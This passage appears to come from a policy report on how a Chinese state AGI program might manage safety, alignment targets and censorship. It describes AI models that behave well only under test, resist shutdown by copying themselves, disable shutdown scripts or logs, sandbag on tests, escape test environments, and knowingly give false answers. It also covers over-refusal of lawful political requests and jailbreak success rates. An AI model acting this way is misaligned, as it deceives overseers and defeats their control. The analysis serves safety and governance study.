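China's crewed space program moved much more slowly. In 1992, the leadership approved crewed spacecraft as the first part of a "three-step" strategy that ended with a space station. *Formation process and contemporary value of “Two Bombs and One Satellite” spirit* (Wang, 2025) traces this strategy back to the weapons program. Four uncrewed Shenzhou capsules flew between 1999 and 2002, and Yang Liwei became the first Chinese astronaut in orbit in October 2003.

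This program also had a political deadline. Its managers had promised a first uncrewed flight by 1999, the 50th anniversary of the People's Republic, and they met the deadline by converting a capsule built for ground tests. They could do this because nobody was on board. Two years later, engineers preparing the third capsule found a bad contact in an electrical connector. They replaced the whole batch, which delayed the launch by about three months.

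Four uncrewed test flights still had not shown engineers how dangerous the rocket's vibration would feel to a person. During Yang's launch, the rocket shook so violently that he thought he was going to die. Engineers reduced the vibration on later flights after hearing his account.

Nuclear power is the clearest example of a halt. On March 16, 2011, five days after the Fukushima disaster began, the State Council stopped approving new nuclear plants. China then had 14 reactors in operation and the world's largest construction program, which *China responds to Fukushima* (Zhou, 2012) puts at 27 more reactors. The government ordered inspections of every nuclear facility, stricter approvals, a new safety plan and a revised development plan. The Belfer Center's *China's Nuclear Energy Industry, One Year After Fukushima* describes China as the only major nuclear-energy country to suspend approvals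 for new plants, though Germany went further by closing reactors.

During the halt, existing reactors kept running and work continued on those already approved (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear approvals get closer in China*). The safety assessment took 14 months, and approvals resumed in October 2012 for a small number of projects using only newer, third-generation designs (World Nuclear News, reporting Premier Wen Jiabao's announcement). All of them had to be on the coast. Before Fukushima, energy officials had talked of up to 40 projects in five years, and at least seven inland provinces had applied for plants (Lan, 2012, *China to resume construction of nuclear plants*).

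The pause did little lasting damage to the industry. China had about 50 gigawatts of nuclear capacity at the end of 2020, compared with the 40 it had originally planned. By July 2026 it was building as much reactor capacity as the rest of the world combined, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). Chinese leaders can therefore cite a case in which they paused for safety and still exceeded their original target.

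### How deadlines become dangerous

An anniversary is a risky deadline because its date is fixed. Testing comes near the end of a project, so it is the easiest thing to shorten when earlier work runs late. Zhou's approach in the 1960s was safer because he gave the test site a range of days and let the choice depend on the weather. Tempting dates for a Chinese AGI program would include the army's centenary in August 2027 and the 80th anniversary of the People's Republic in October 2029.

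Promotion makes the pressure worse. An official gets credit for opening a railway while still in the job, but a hidden fault may appear under a successor. Beijing has tried to correct this by making safety count toward promotion too. From 2004, it set limits on accidental deaths for each province, and exceeding them could hurt officials' chances of promotion. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) found that reported deaths clustered suspiciously just below the limits, which suggests that some officials adjusted the numbers. But accidental deaths fell more in provinces that extended the incentives to city officials, so the policy probably saved lives as well.

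A leader who receives adjusted numbers cannot judge when to stop. Zhou partly solved this by sending each ministry's staff into the other's workplaces, where they could see problems for themselves. After studying Wenzhou, Zhang Tao (2019) proposed an open and anonymous system for reporting accidents. Such a system would help most in a secret program, where employees cannot complain publicly.

Secrecy can also leave senior officials ignorant. Zhao writes that in 2019 the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry told a conference that launching nuclear missiles on warning of an attack would contradict China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first. He apparently didn't know that the military was already working toward that capability.

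The same leaders who set a deadline can stop a whole industry, as they did with nuclear plants and railways in 2011. This is an advantage over a system in which rival companies would each have to agree to stop. But both halts followed accidents seen around the world. Deadline pressure is also common outside China. In 1986, managers launched the American space shuttle Challenger after engineers had warned that cold weather might damage its seals, and seven astronauts died.

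### Testing missiles and testing AI

Zhou's engineers could learn a lot from a cold test because a missile flies the same way whether or not its warhead is live. But an advanced AI system might recognize that it was being tested and behave well only during the test. A developer could then run as many stages as the Shenzhou program did and still learn little about how the system would act once it had real power. The self-destruct test has a similar weakness as a model for AI. Unlike a missile, a capable AI might resist an order to destroy itself by copying itself elsewhere or persuading someone not to switch it off.

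AI accidents would also be harder to learn from. A crashed rocket leaves debris, and engineers can return to zero by reproducing the fault. A dangerous AI might do damage gradually, or in ways that look like human error, and investigators might be unable to reproduce the failure. The leadership's power to halt a sector would help little if nobody noticed the accident, or if the first one was too large to recover from.

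Some of Zhou's methods would transfer well to an AGI program. He made one ministry responsible for preventing a crash and another for preventing a nuclear explosion if the missile crashed anyway. An AGI program could likewise have one team try to align the system while another, which did not report to the first, assumed that alignment had failed and built controls to contain the system. It could also let safety staff cross secrecy barriers, as the 14 missile specialists did in Qinghai, and let testers choose from a range of dates.

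Jiang's conclusion is less encouraging for an AGI program. Like Li Zhe, he thinks the whole-nation system has no advantage in basic research, where there are many unknowns. Making a highly capable AI reliably safe is mostly that kind of research. Qian's academy could require 17 ground tests before launch because its engineers knew what could break, but nobody can yet write a comparable list of tests for AGI.

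Safety also depends on the reason for the hurry. When China paused nuclear power approvals in 2011, no rival could have gained a decisive advantage, and China lost mainly money and electricity by waiting. In 1966, according to a Chinese history quoted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, the leaders considered a usable nuclear weapon a matter of life or death, and they accepted the risk of an accident over their own people. A matching AGI program would begin because Beijing feared losing to the United States, so its leaders would probably weigh risks more as they did in 1966 than in 2011.

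## What would a Party-led program train its AI to be loyal to?

A Party-led AGI program would have to choose an alignment target, meaning what or whom its AI should be loyal to. Beijing has published detailed rules on what chatbots may tell the public, but none on whom an AGI should obey. The chatbot rules are still the best place to start, because Chinese developers already put them into practice and outside researchers have measured some of the results.

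### The rules for public AI services

Since August 15, 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to follow the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 4 requires them to uphold "core socialist values", an official list that ranges from patriotism to the rule of law. It prohibits content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Alongside these political controls, the article includes ordinary consumer protections, such as a ban on discrimination and safeguards for privacy.

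Services that could sway public opinion or mobilize people must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

Article 2 of the measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A secret AGI program would almost certainly qualify. Its leaders could impose the same restrictions by order, but the measures would not require them to.

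The technical standard for public services took effect on November 1, 2025. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest include commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. Developers test for these risks as follows:

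| What the developer tests | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in general | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, checked by people | – | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% acceptable |
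| Training data, checked by software | – | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The 90 percent mark is in the standard's main text, and the other figures are in a reference appendix. CSET, which published the English translation, considers it unclear whether regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing fiercely.

A developer has to teach its model acceptable answers to political questions, because the model can't pass the test by refusing them all. The questions it should answer include ones about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs.

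That work begins with the training data. The developer samples each source and rejects it if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It then filters what it keeps, using human checks, classification software and a list of at least 10,000 keywords that staff update every week. Next, it trains the model on approved examples, including refusals of extreme requests, and uses the test questions to find and correct bad answers. Finally, the developer adds filters that screen what users type and what the model writes, suspends users who keep asking for forbidden content, and hires people to monitor the service. But the 90 percent test applies to the model's unfiltered answers, so the developer has to train the politics into the model itself.

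Regulators do check whether companies comply. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes an enforcement campaign from April to July 2025. The internet regulator reported afterward that one company, Baichuan, had stopped using questionable data sources, and that others had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content.

The 31 risks do not include an AI deceiving or resisting its own developers. The standard does tell developers to look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behavior. But a model could meet every threshold in the table without being loyal to anyone.

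### What the censorship experiments found

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. Most of the models were from 2023, but DeepSeek and GPT-4o were from 2025. When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan refused about 60 percent of them, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The five American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

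The gap in refusals was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, so weaker technology can't be the whole explanation. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the 2023 measures took effect. This suggests the rules increased refusals, though one model is weak evidence.

A model might also refuse political questions because it is cautious about everything. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes checking for this by removing the politics from a request and seeing whether the model still refuses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, changed the country instead. They wrote 72 requests about lawful, nonviolent political activity, each in three versions that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6)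 refused 86 percent of the English requests about China, 24 percent of those about a foreign democracy and about 29 percent of those about a fictional place. Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese.

The Chinese models were more likely to refuse requests for organizing than for criticism. They refused 54 percent of requests to organize people in *support* of a government, compared with 42 percent of requests that criticized one without organizing anyone. China's human censors also often tolerate harsh criticism but suppress posts that could lead people to organize. The models evaded the request without openly refusing in 23 percent of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2 percent in English.

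*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related change in models that interpret images. The study ran 21,708 trials on nine models, seven of them Chinese, using pictures and names connected with subjects such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Taiwan. The Chinese models promoted the official account in 18.7 percent of trials in Chinese and 7.1 percent in English. The other two models did so in 6.4 percent of trials in Chinese and 1.6 percent in English. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the rate of promoting the official account rose from 4.8 to 33 percent, while the refusal rate fell from 9 to 4.6 percent. Some answers described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a military parade.

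The rise across the Qwen generations warrants some caution, because the models also differed in size and design. Two AI systems judged the answers, and human experts often disagreed about which ones promoted the official account. But the Chinese standard would encourage this trend, since it penalizes developers whose models refuse ordinary questions about politics.

Non-Chinese models also moved toward Beijing's position when prompted in Chinese, although no Chinese regulator had trained them. Training data is a likely reason. Waight (2026) describes how state-coordinated media can influence AI systems that a government does not regulate, because their developers train on it.

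### The US government's evaluations

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as American models. That November it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Its answers agreed with about 26 percent of Party talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026, it published results on capability and cost but no censorship score.

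CAISI has an interest in these findings. The Trump administration directed it to assess "malign foreign influence" from rivals' AI, and the commerce secretary used the DeepSeek evaluation to declare that "American AI dominates". Still, university researchers using different questions reached similar conclusions. CAISI also reported that Kimi was relatively uncensored in English, a result that would undercut an effort to scare American customers away from it.

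European agencies have raised similar concerns. Estonia's foreign intelligence service, quoted by Cook, complained that DeepSeek hid key information and inserted Chinese propaganda in answers about Estonian security. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official slant. Some of the slant can be removed, however. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, and a model distilled from it that said the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

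### Four possible targets

China's current rules aim to control what AI models say. Developers train models to avoid forbidden statements and give acceptable ones, but this doesn't determine whose orders the models will follow. A model can defend the Party in conversation and still obey someone who hijacks it. In CAISI's tests of hijacking, agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those running leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

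A program could instead train its AI to obey its authorized operators within the law, and to let them correct it or shut it down. The operator might be a company, a national laboratory or the Central Science and Technology Commission. Developers can test this obedience fairly easily by giving the AI an order and seeing what it does. The weakness is that operators may be dishonest or take orders from someone who is.

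Loyalty to the Party would mean serving the Party as an institution, even against the operator's wishes. China's army already works this way, answering to the Party rather than the government. But the Party has about 100 million members, who do not all want the same things, so the developers would need to specify who speaks for it. If the AI simply obeys the Central Committee, this is much like training it to obey its operator, with the Committee as the operator. If it is supposed to serve the Party's true interests, it has to decide for itself what those are, and it might resist correction by officials it thinks are wrong about them.

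Finally, developers could make the AI loyal to one leader. It would then support him even if the rest of the leadership voted to remove him. His death would also create a succession problem, because the AI would either have nobody to obey or keep pursuing what it believed he had wanted.

The four targets would usually produce similar behavior, because the leader heads the Party, the Party directs the state, and the state supervises the operators. The choice matters when these authorities disagree or when the truth embarrasses one of them.

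### An adviser with bad news

In an invented case, China's leader has personally ordered the provinces to turn orchards and fish ponds into grain fields. The provinces report that the harvest has risen by 6 percent. An AI adviser compares satellite images, fertilizer sales and rail freight, and estimates that the harvest has fallen by 4 percent because the new fields have poor soil. If the policy continues, grain reserves will drop below a safe level in 18 months. A planning official, whose superior helped design the policy, asks the AI for a report.

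| Target | What the AI reports | Who learns about the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Approved speech | The harvest is "generally stable" and some areas could improve their implementation | Perhaps nobody, unless the official asks in a way that avoids the restrictions |
| Lawful operators | The harvest fell by 4 percent, with the cause and the date when reserves will run low | The official, who can decide not to pass it on |
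| The Party | The full findings if the AI thinks the Party needs them, or a softer version if it thinks unity is more important | Possibly the Central Committee, even without the official's permission |
| One leader | The full findings for the leader, with advice on blaming the provinces, and reassurance for everyone else | The leader |

Obedience to operators works reasonably well here, though much depends on the official. Falsifying official statistics is illegal in China, so the AI should refuse to change the 4 percent figure, but it would have no reason to object if the official withheld the report.

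An AI loyal to one leader seems likely to give him excellent information, but only if its developers train it to serve his interests. Developers often train models by rewarding answers that people rate highly. If the raters were afraid to reward criticism of the leader, the AI would learn to please him rather than serve his interests, even if nobody intended this, and he would receive the same reassurance as everyone else.

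None of the four targets guarantees honesty. Developers would have to require it separately, for example by training the AI to give every authorized reader the same figures, no matter whom they embarrass. Honesty is compatible with obedience to operators, but it conflicts with approved speech whenever an accurate statement would harm the nation's image.

A Party-led program would probably train public versions of its AI to follow the speech rules and internal versions to obey operators under a Party committee's control. Officials would call this loyalty to the Party. An explicit order to make the AI loyal to Xi Jinping alone seems less likely, because other senior leaders would have good reason to fear it. But Party members must already uphold Xi's position as the "core" of the leadership, so an AI trained to follow Party rules would also learn some personal loyalty to him.

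### Whether regime security would make the Party careful

A ruling party that worries constantly about losing power has a strong reason not to build an AI it cannot control. The Party distrusts large organizations outside its command, even friendly ones, and an AI that nobody could correct might be able to organize people, money and machines better than any of them. Hengesbaugh argues in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* that both China and the United States have reasons to want stronger controls.

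The best recent evidence is an article on AI that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September 2026. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the article, in which Chen calls innovation the main driving force of AI policy and security its baseline requirement. He also wants a system for preventing and controlling AI risks. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the first of the six risks he listed was that AI was "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security."

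But Chen described that risk mainly as people misusing AI. He warned that "hostile forces" could use it to fabricate political rumors and stir up confrontation cheaply and in large quantities. Censors and police can respond by filtering content and by identifying and punishing users, but these measures would do little about an AI that disobeyed its operators. A government could therefore spend heavily on what it calls AI security and still be unprepared for loss of control, although Chinese frameworks for frontier risks do address that danger.

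Regime security can also be a reason to hurry. In the same article, Chen describes AI as a new arena of rivalry between major powers and calls for using the new system to mobilize the whole nation. If leaders believed that an American AGI could undermine the Party's rule, they would have to weigh that threat against the risk of losing control of their own AGI. The second risk would be easier to discount, because the evidence for it would be technical arguments about a system that still appeared to be working.

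The Party would therefore probably fund strong controls, and might stop a program if engineers showed it convincing evidence of danger. That is an advantage over a leadership that didn't care. But the Party's leaders could want control without knowing how to achieve it, and they would need honest reports from their engineers and their AI.

### What loyalty training might teach

Political training could make those honest reports less likely. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with 90 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models frequently gave false answers but occasionally gave correct ones, which shows they had the facts. They could also judge fairly accurately whether their own answers were false. The researchers tried many ways of making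 the models more honest, but none eliminated the false answers.

This is close to the behavior that alignment researchers fear most, in which a system has learned the truth but gives its overseers a different answer because training rewarded it. It matters even if the Qwen models have no plan of their own. Liu and colleagues likewise found that Chinese models could distinguish criticism from organizing when asked to classify requests, but still refused many requests that were only criticism. In both experiments, training had led models to give users responses that did not match what the models could recognize.

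The danger depends on how far the habit spreads. A model might learn a narrow rule, such as giving the official account of Tiananmen, and stay honest about everything else. Kimi's much lower scores in English, along with Pan and Xu's results on less sensitive subjects, suggest that much of the training is fairly narrow. But a more capable model might learn the broader rule of saying whatever the authorities want to hear. Researchers could test this by giving political training to only one of two copies of a model, then comparing how often each hid its mistakes in ordinary work such as coding. None of these experiments made that comparison.

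Even narrow training could cause trouble in an AGI program, because the program would be a politically sensitive subject. Suppose the leadership has declared an AI system a national triumph, and an AI monitor finds that the system has been disabling its own logs. Reporting this would embarrass the leadership and might harm the nation's image, so a monitor trained on the current speech rules might describe the problem vaguely or leave it out. The developers could and should exempt safety reports from those rules, but they would have to do so deliberately and test whether the exemption worked.

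The Party would lose useful information too. Officials already have reasons to withhold bad news from leaders, and an AI adviser could help leaders learn it anyway. Liu and colleagues point out that authoritarian governments usually tolerate some criticism because it reveals failed policies and local abuses. The Chinese models also block this information, because they refuse so many requests that are merely critical. Developers have little reason to fix this, since regulators are more likely to punish a forbidden answer than an unhelpful one.

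Political training may also be easy to defeat. Liu and colleagues used automated rewording to get help with 74.5 percent of the English political requests that Chinese models had first refused. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. A foreign intelligence service would presumably try similar attacks on a Party-loyal AGI. This weakness gives the Party a selfish reason to fund deeper alignment research, but the same research could make an AI's personal loyalty to a leader more reliable.

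Training AI to obey only the top leader would seriously change Chinese politics. Today a leader who wants to ignore the rest of the Party still needs soldiers, police, censors and engineers to carry out his orders, and some of them might hesitate. If AI systems did most of this work and obeyed only him, he would need far fewer people. His colleagues would have reason to prevent this by requiring several bodies to approve major changes to the AI's training. They would also be tempted to insert backdoors that make the AI secretly obey their own factions, and the engineers best placed to find a backdoor might work for the people who put it there.

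### Whether an American program would be different

An American crash program would face a loyalty problem too. Its AI might have to choose between the company that built it, the agency that paid for it, the president and the law. The USCC's proposal would give the executive branch broad contracting authority but doesn't specify whose orders the AI should follow. A president could want a flattering adviser as much as a general secretary could. US officials also make political demands of AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and the government would judge which models were neutral.

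If an American AI adviser found that a president's tariff policy was failing, it would report this accurately or distort it depending on which of the four targets it was trained to be loyal to, much as a Chinese adviser would. An AGI would therefore not be safe simply because Americans had built it, though this doesn't mean the two programs would be equally bad.

The experiments show that Chinese and American developers are starting from very different models. The Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests about China. The four American models refused none of the requests about foreign democracies, a group that in Liu and colleagues' requests included the United States, with cities such as Washington and Atlanta. The American models did refuse 23 percent of the requests about China and were more reluctant to help with organizing, but they showed no comparable tendency to protect their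 own government. These were commercial products, however, and a government program could train its models differently.

American institutions also make misuse easier to expose. Courts can rule against the president, Congress can demand documents, reporters can test public models, and engineers can resign and join a competitor. Washington would weaken most of these checks if it moved the best models into a classified program. Reporters could no longer test the models, and few people outside the executive branch would know how they had been trained to respond when the president was wrong.

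## What influence would Chinese AI safety researchers have?

China's AI safety researchers would be among the people most likely to notice if a Party-led AGI began hiding things from its developers. They are few, but some senior ones can reach top officials. If China started its own crash program, officials would probably listen to them and perhaps give them more compute than they have now. The researchers would be much less likely to get the power to delay a training run that the leadership wanted.

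### The institutions

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) represents this community abroad. It launched in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris, and its organizers call it China's version of the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in 2023. The British and American institutes test companies' models, but CnAISDA had shown few signs of doing so by June 2025, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which drew on dozens of interviews. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions and had no formal secretariat at that point. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had been bidding to become China's institute, and a network spared the government from choosing one of them.

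Several other bodies do test models:

| Institution | Work on AI safety | Support and links to government |
|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Talks to foreign institutes and advises the government | Leaders say it has official backing; address at Tsinghua University |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Tests models for extreme risks, and trains its own | State-backed; its director chairs a national standards group |
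| Concordia AI | Monitors models and helps companies write safety frameworks | Independent social enterprise that advises government bodies |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Tests models, and trains its own | Government-backed |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Tests Chinese models and makes security tools | Acts as the city's own safety institute |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Runs safety assessments that companies can join | Belongs to the industry ministry |

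Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the money goes to safety, because the largest of these institutions also build AI. The field is still small. Brian Tse, who founded Concordia, told The Cognitive Revolution that his team had counted about 31 groups in China with at least a few published papers on AI safety.

In the standards group, these researchers' colleagues include people from state security bodies. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group and used its first meeting to call for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". One of his four vice-chairs comes from CAICT, and the others come from the national computer emergency team, a police ministry research institute, and a testing center that Western researchers link to the Ministry of State Security.

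### The senior figures

Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He leads Tsinghua's College of AI, and Xi has praised his work in a public letter. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, Yao compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, advises the State Council and chaired the expert body behind a 2021 set of ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has warned the UN Security Council about human extinction. He also sits on a national committee for AI governance and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, wrote a newspaper article about the launch of CnAISDA, although its website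 doesn't list her.

Singer and colleagues think these people are genuinely worried about catastrophe but are less sure that the government is. They suspect it backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

Access also doesn't give safety researchers authority. Lee (2026) writes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the people who worry about frontier risks appear to have far less institutional power than the security and industrial bureaucracies. Lee works for an American think tank that focuses on competition with China, but the institutions' formal powers support this judgment. The cyberspace regulator can block a product and the industry ministry can direct money, while Yao and Xue can do little more than advise.

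### What the frameworks ask for

The main national document is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that TC260 drafted it with research institutes and companies under the cyberspace regulator's guidance. The first version appeared in 2024. The second, in 2025, added the misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as a risk, along with a method for grading risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

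The third version of the framework divides risks into those inside the technology, those that arise in use, and wider effects on society. It is surprisingly direct about loss of control, describing models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, models that deliberately did worse when they detected a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself, perhaps faster than people can predict or control. The framework fills a gap, because the standard for public chatbots does not cover such behavior.

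But companies don't have to follow the framework. A Chinese law professor explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that it is a benchmark that regulators may use. The framework also calls innovation the "first priority" and lists foreign export controls among the safety risks, so a ministry could cite it to justify developing AI faster.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia wrote a more demanding framework in 2025. It covers seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. For each danger, a "yellow line" marks an early warning and a "red line" marks an intolerable risk. Developers can release a model below the yellow line with routine monitoring. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and tighter control over who uses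 it. If a model is beyond the red line, developers should suspend its development or release. In their first tests, the two organizations evaluated more than 20 models and found none beyond a red line.

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* reads this framework as requiring tests for extreme risks before release. That may be too late for AGI, because a dangerous system could steal its own weights or manipulate staff during training. The framework is voluntary, and its red lines would stop a national program only if the program's leaders adopted them.

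Chinese companies have also made safety promises. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Seoul commitments of May 2024, which ask developers to set thresholds for severe risks and not to build or release a model if they can't keep its risks below those thresholds. That December, other Chinese companies joined a domestic pledge that covers safety teams and adversarial testing. Singer has called the overlap with American promises a surprising consensus. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals seriously constrain what Chinese companies and scientists can do. Both may be right, since a company can sincerely promise to test its models and still be unable to refuse an order.

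### What companies test and publish

Chinese companies test for dangerous capabilities more than they report on them. DeepSeek reportedly evaluates its models for frontier risks but doesn't release the results, according to Lee. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits Zhipu with sharing more about its risk assessments, although the reviewers thought disclosures across the industry still fell short.

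In August 2026 Zhipu delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities. A Concordia researcher quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for such a delay. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company conceded it could not control how people modified the model after release.

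Moonshot went further in October, removing hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and saying it did not want its open weights to advance the frontier of cyberattacks, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Moonshot gave up real capability by doing this. But it acted about a week after Beijing proposed export controls on AI tools that find software vulnerabilities, so it may have wanted to satisfy regulators as well as hinder hackers.

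Outside tests suggest that safeguards against misuse are improving faster than protection against loss of control. Concordia's risk index combines a model's dangerous abilities with the strength of its safeguards. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reported that over one year the highest score rose by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks and 50 percent for loss of control. These figures cover both American and Chinese models. According to the archive of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, Concordia announced in May 2026 that misuse safeguards were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated, and in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

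Other Chinese evaluations focus on misuse. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) describes one that gave 38 models 313 high-risk science questions. Such a test can show whether a model would help a poisoner, but it reveals little about whether the model would obey a shutdown order. CAICT also invites companies to register for its assessments (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*), so a company with an alarming model could choose not to register.

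### A warning inside the program

Suppose Beijing has merged its best teams into a national laboratory that is three weeks into a four-month training run. A tester finds that the model is poor at hacking when the task looks like a test and excellent when it looks like ordinary work. She suspects it is hiding its abilities and wants to stop the run until somebody can explain the difference.

A safety researcher would report a concern first to her team leader, who can order more tests. The head of safety can recommend a delay. The laboratory's director could probably halt training for a few days and call it a technical problem. A longer pause would threaten the deadline, so the director would have to explain it to the laboratory's Party committee and the Central Science and Technology Commission. Only the commission or Xi could safely approve a delay of months.

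Ding Xuexiang, who heads the commission, might be receptive. In a speech at Davos in January 2025, he warned against unrestrained competition in AI (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). But the tester's result would reach him only through several people with reasons to soften it.

She might also try to reach Yao or Xue, who could write to the leadership directly. This would work only if they had clearance and she had permission to talk to them. In a program as compartmentalized as the Shenzhen chip laboratory, both conditions might fail.

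A safety researcher's chances of getting training paused would depend on how the program was designed. If companies were competing for state support, her employer would fear that pausing would lose it chips to a rival that kept training. In a consortium led by Huawei, she might be on loan from a university and could return to her job there if Huawei sent her away.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes seven functions that a US government program would need. They also serve as a checklist for a Chinese one:

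| Function | What it requires | Nearest Chinese equivalent | Prospects in a matching program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular reports, emergency channels and a way to dissent | Guidelines for grading and handling AI incidents | Good for reports, poor for dissent |
| Pause protocols | Set thresholds, with both staff and leaders able to stop work | Voluntary red lines | Good for leaders, poor for staff |
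| Board oversight | Technical experts with legal power to block training | Expert committees that advise | Poor |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Auditors and risk forecasters separate from managers | CAICT, Concordia and Party inspectors | Fair, if they can see the models |
| Geopolitics division | Tracking rivals and planning for crises | Intelligence and foreign-affairs bodies | Very good |
| Verification project | Technology for checking an international agreement | No announced national project | Uncertain |
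| Automated research plan | Limits on what AI may do in AI research | Proposed limits on the autonomy of agents | Fair |

China is strongest at functions that help leaders learn things or give orders, and weakest at those that would let someone else block their decisions. The commission could appoint a board of scientists and promise to respect its decisions, but it could dismiss the board at any time. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the American board its powers by law, which would make them harder for a president to ignore.

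Reporting rules would be fairly easy to copy. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a report at fixed intervals, another whenever a listed dangerous ability appears, and another whenever "effective compute", which also counts better algorithms, grows by a set factor. When she wrote, OpenAI's factor was two, Anthropic's four and Google DeepMind's six. If a program's effective compute grew 64-fold, OpenAI's rule would trigger six rounds of tests, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two. For emergencies she points to CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, it cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

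China already has part of this. In September 2025, TC260 published guidelines for classifying and responding to AI incidents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The guidelines would help if everyone agreed that a failure was an incident. But the tester in the example has only a suspicious pattern, and her superiors could reasonably argue that it isn't one.

For cases like hers, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel that has to resolve complaints instead of recording them. A surrogate would argue the employee's case so that she could stay anonymous. In September 2019, China's State Council called for whistleblower systems with large rewards and strict protection for insiders who reported serious hazards. Three months later Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private chat about a new SARS-like illness. Police reprimanded him for spreading rumors.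 They withdrew the reprimand only after he had died of COVID-19 and investigators from Beijing had examined the case.

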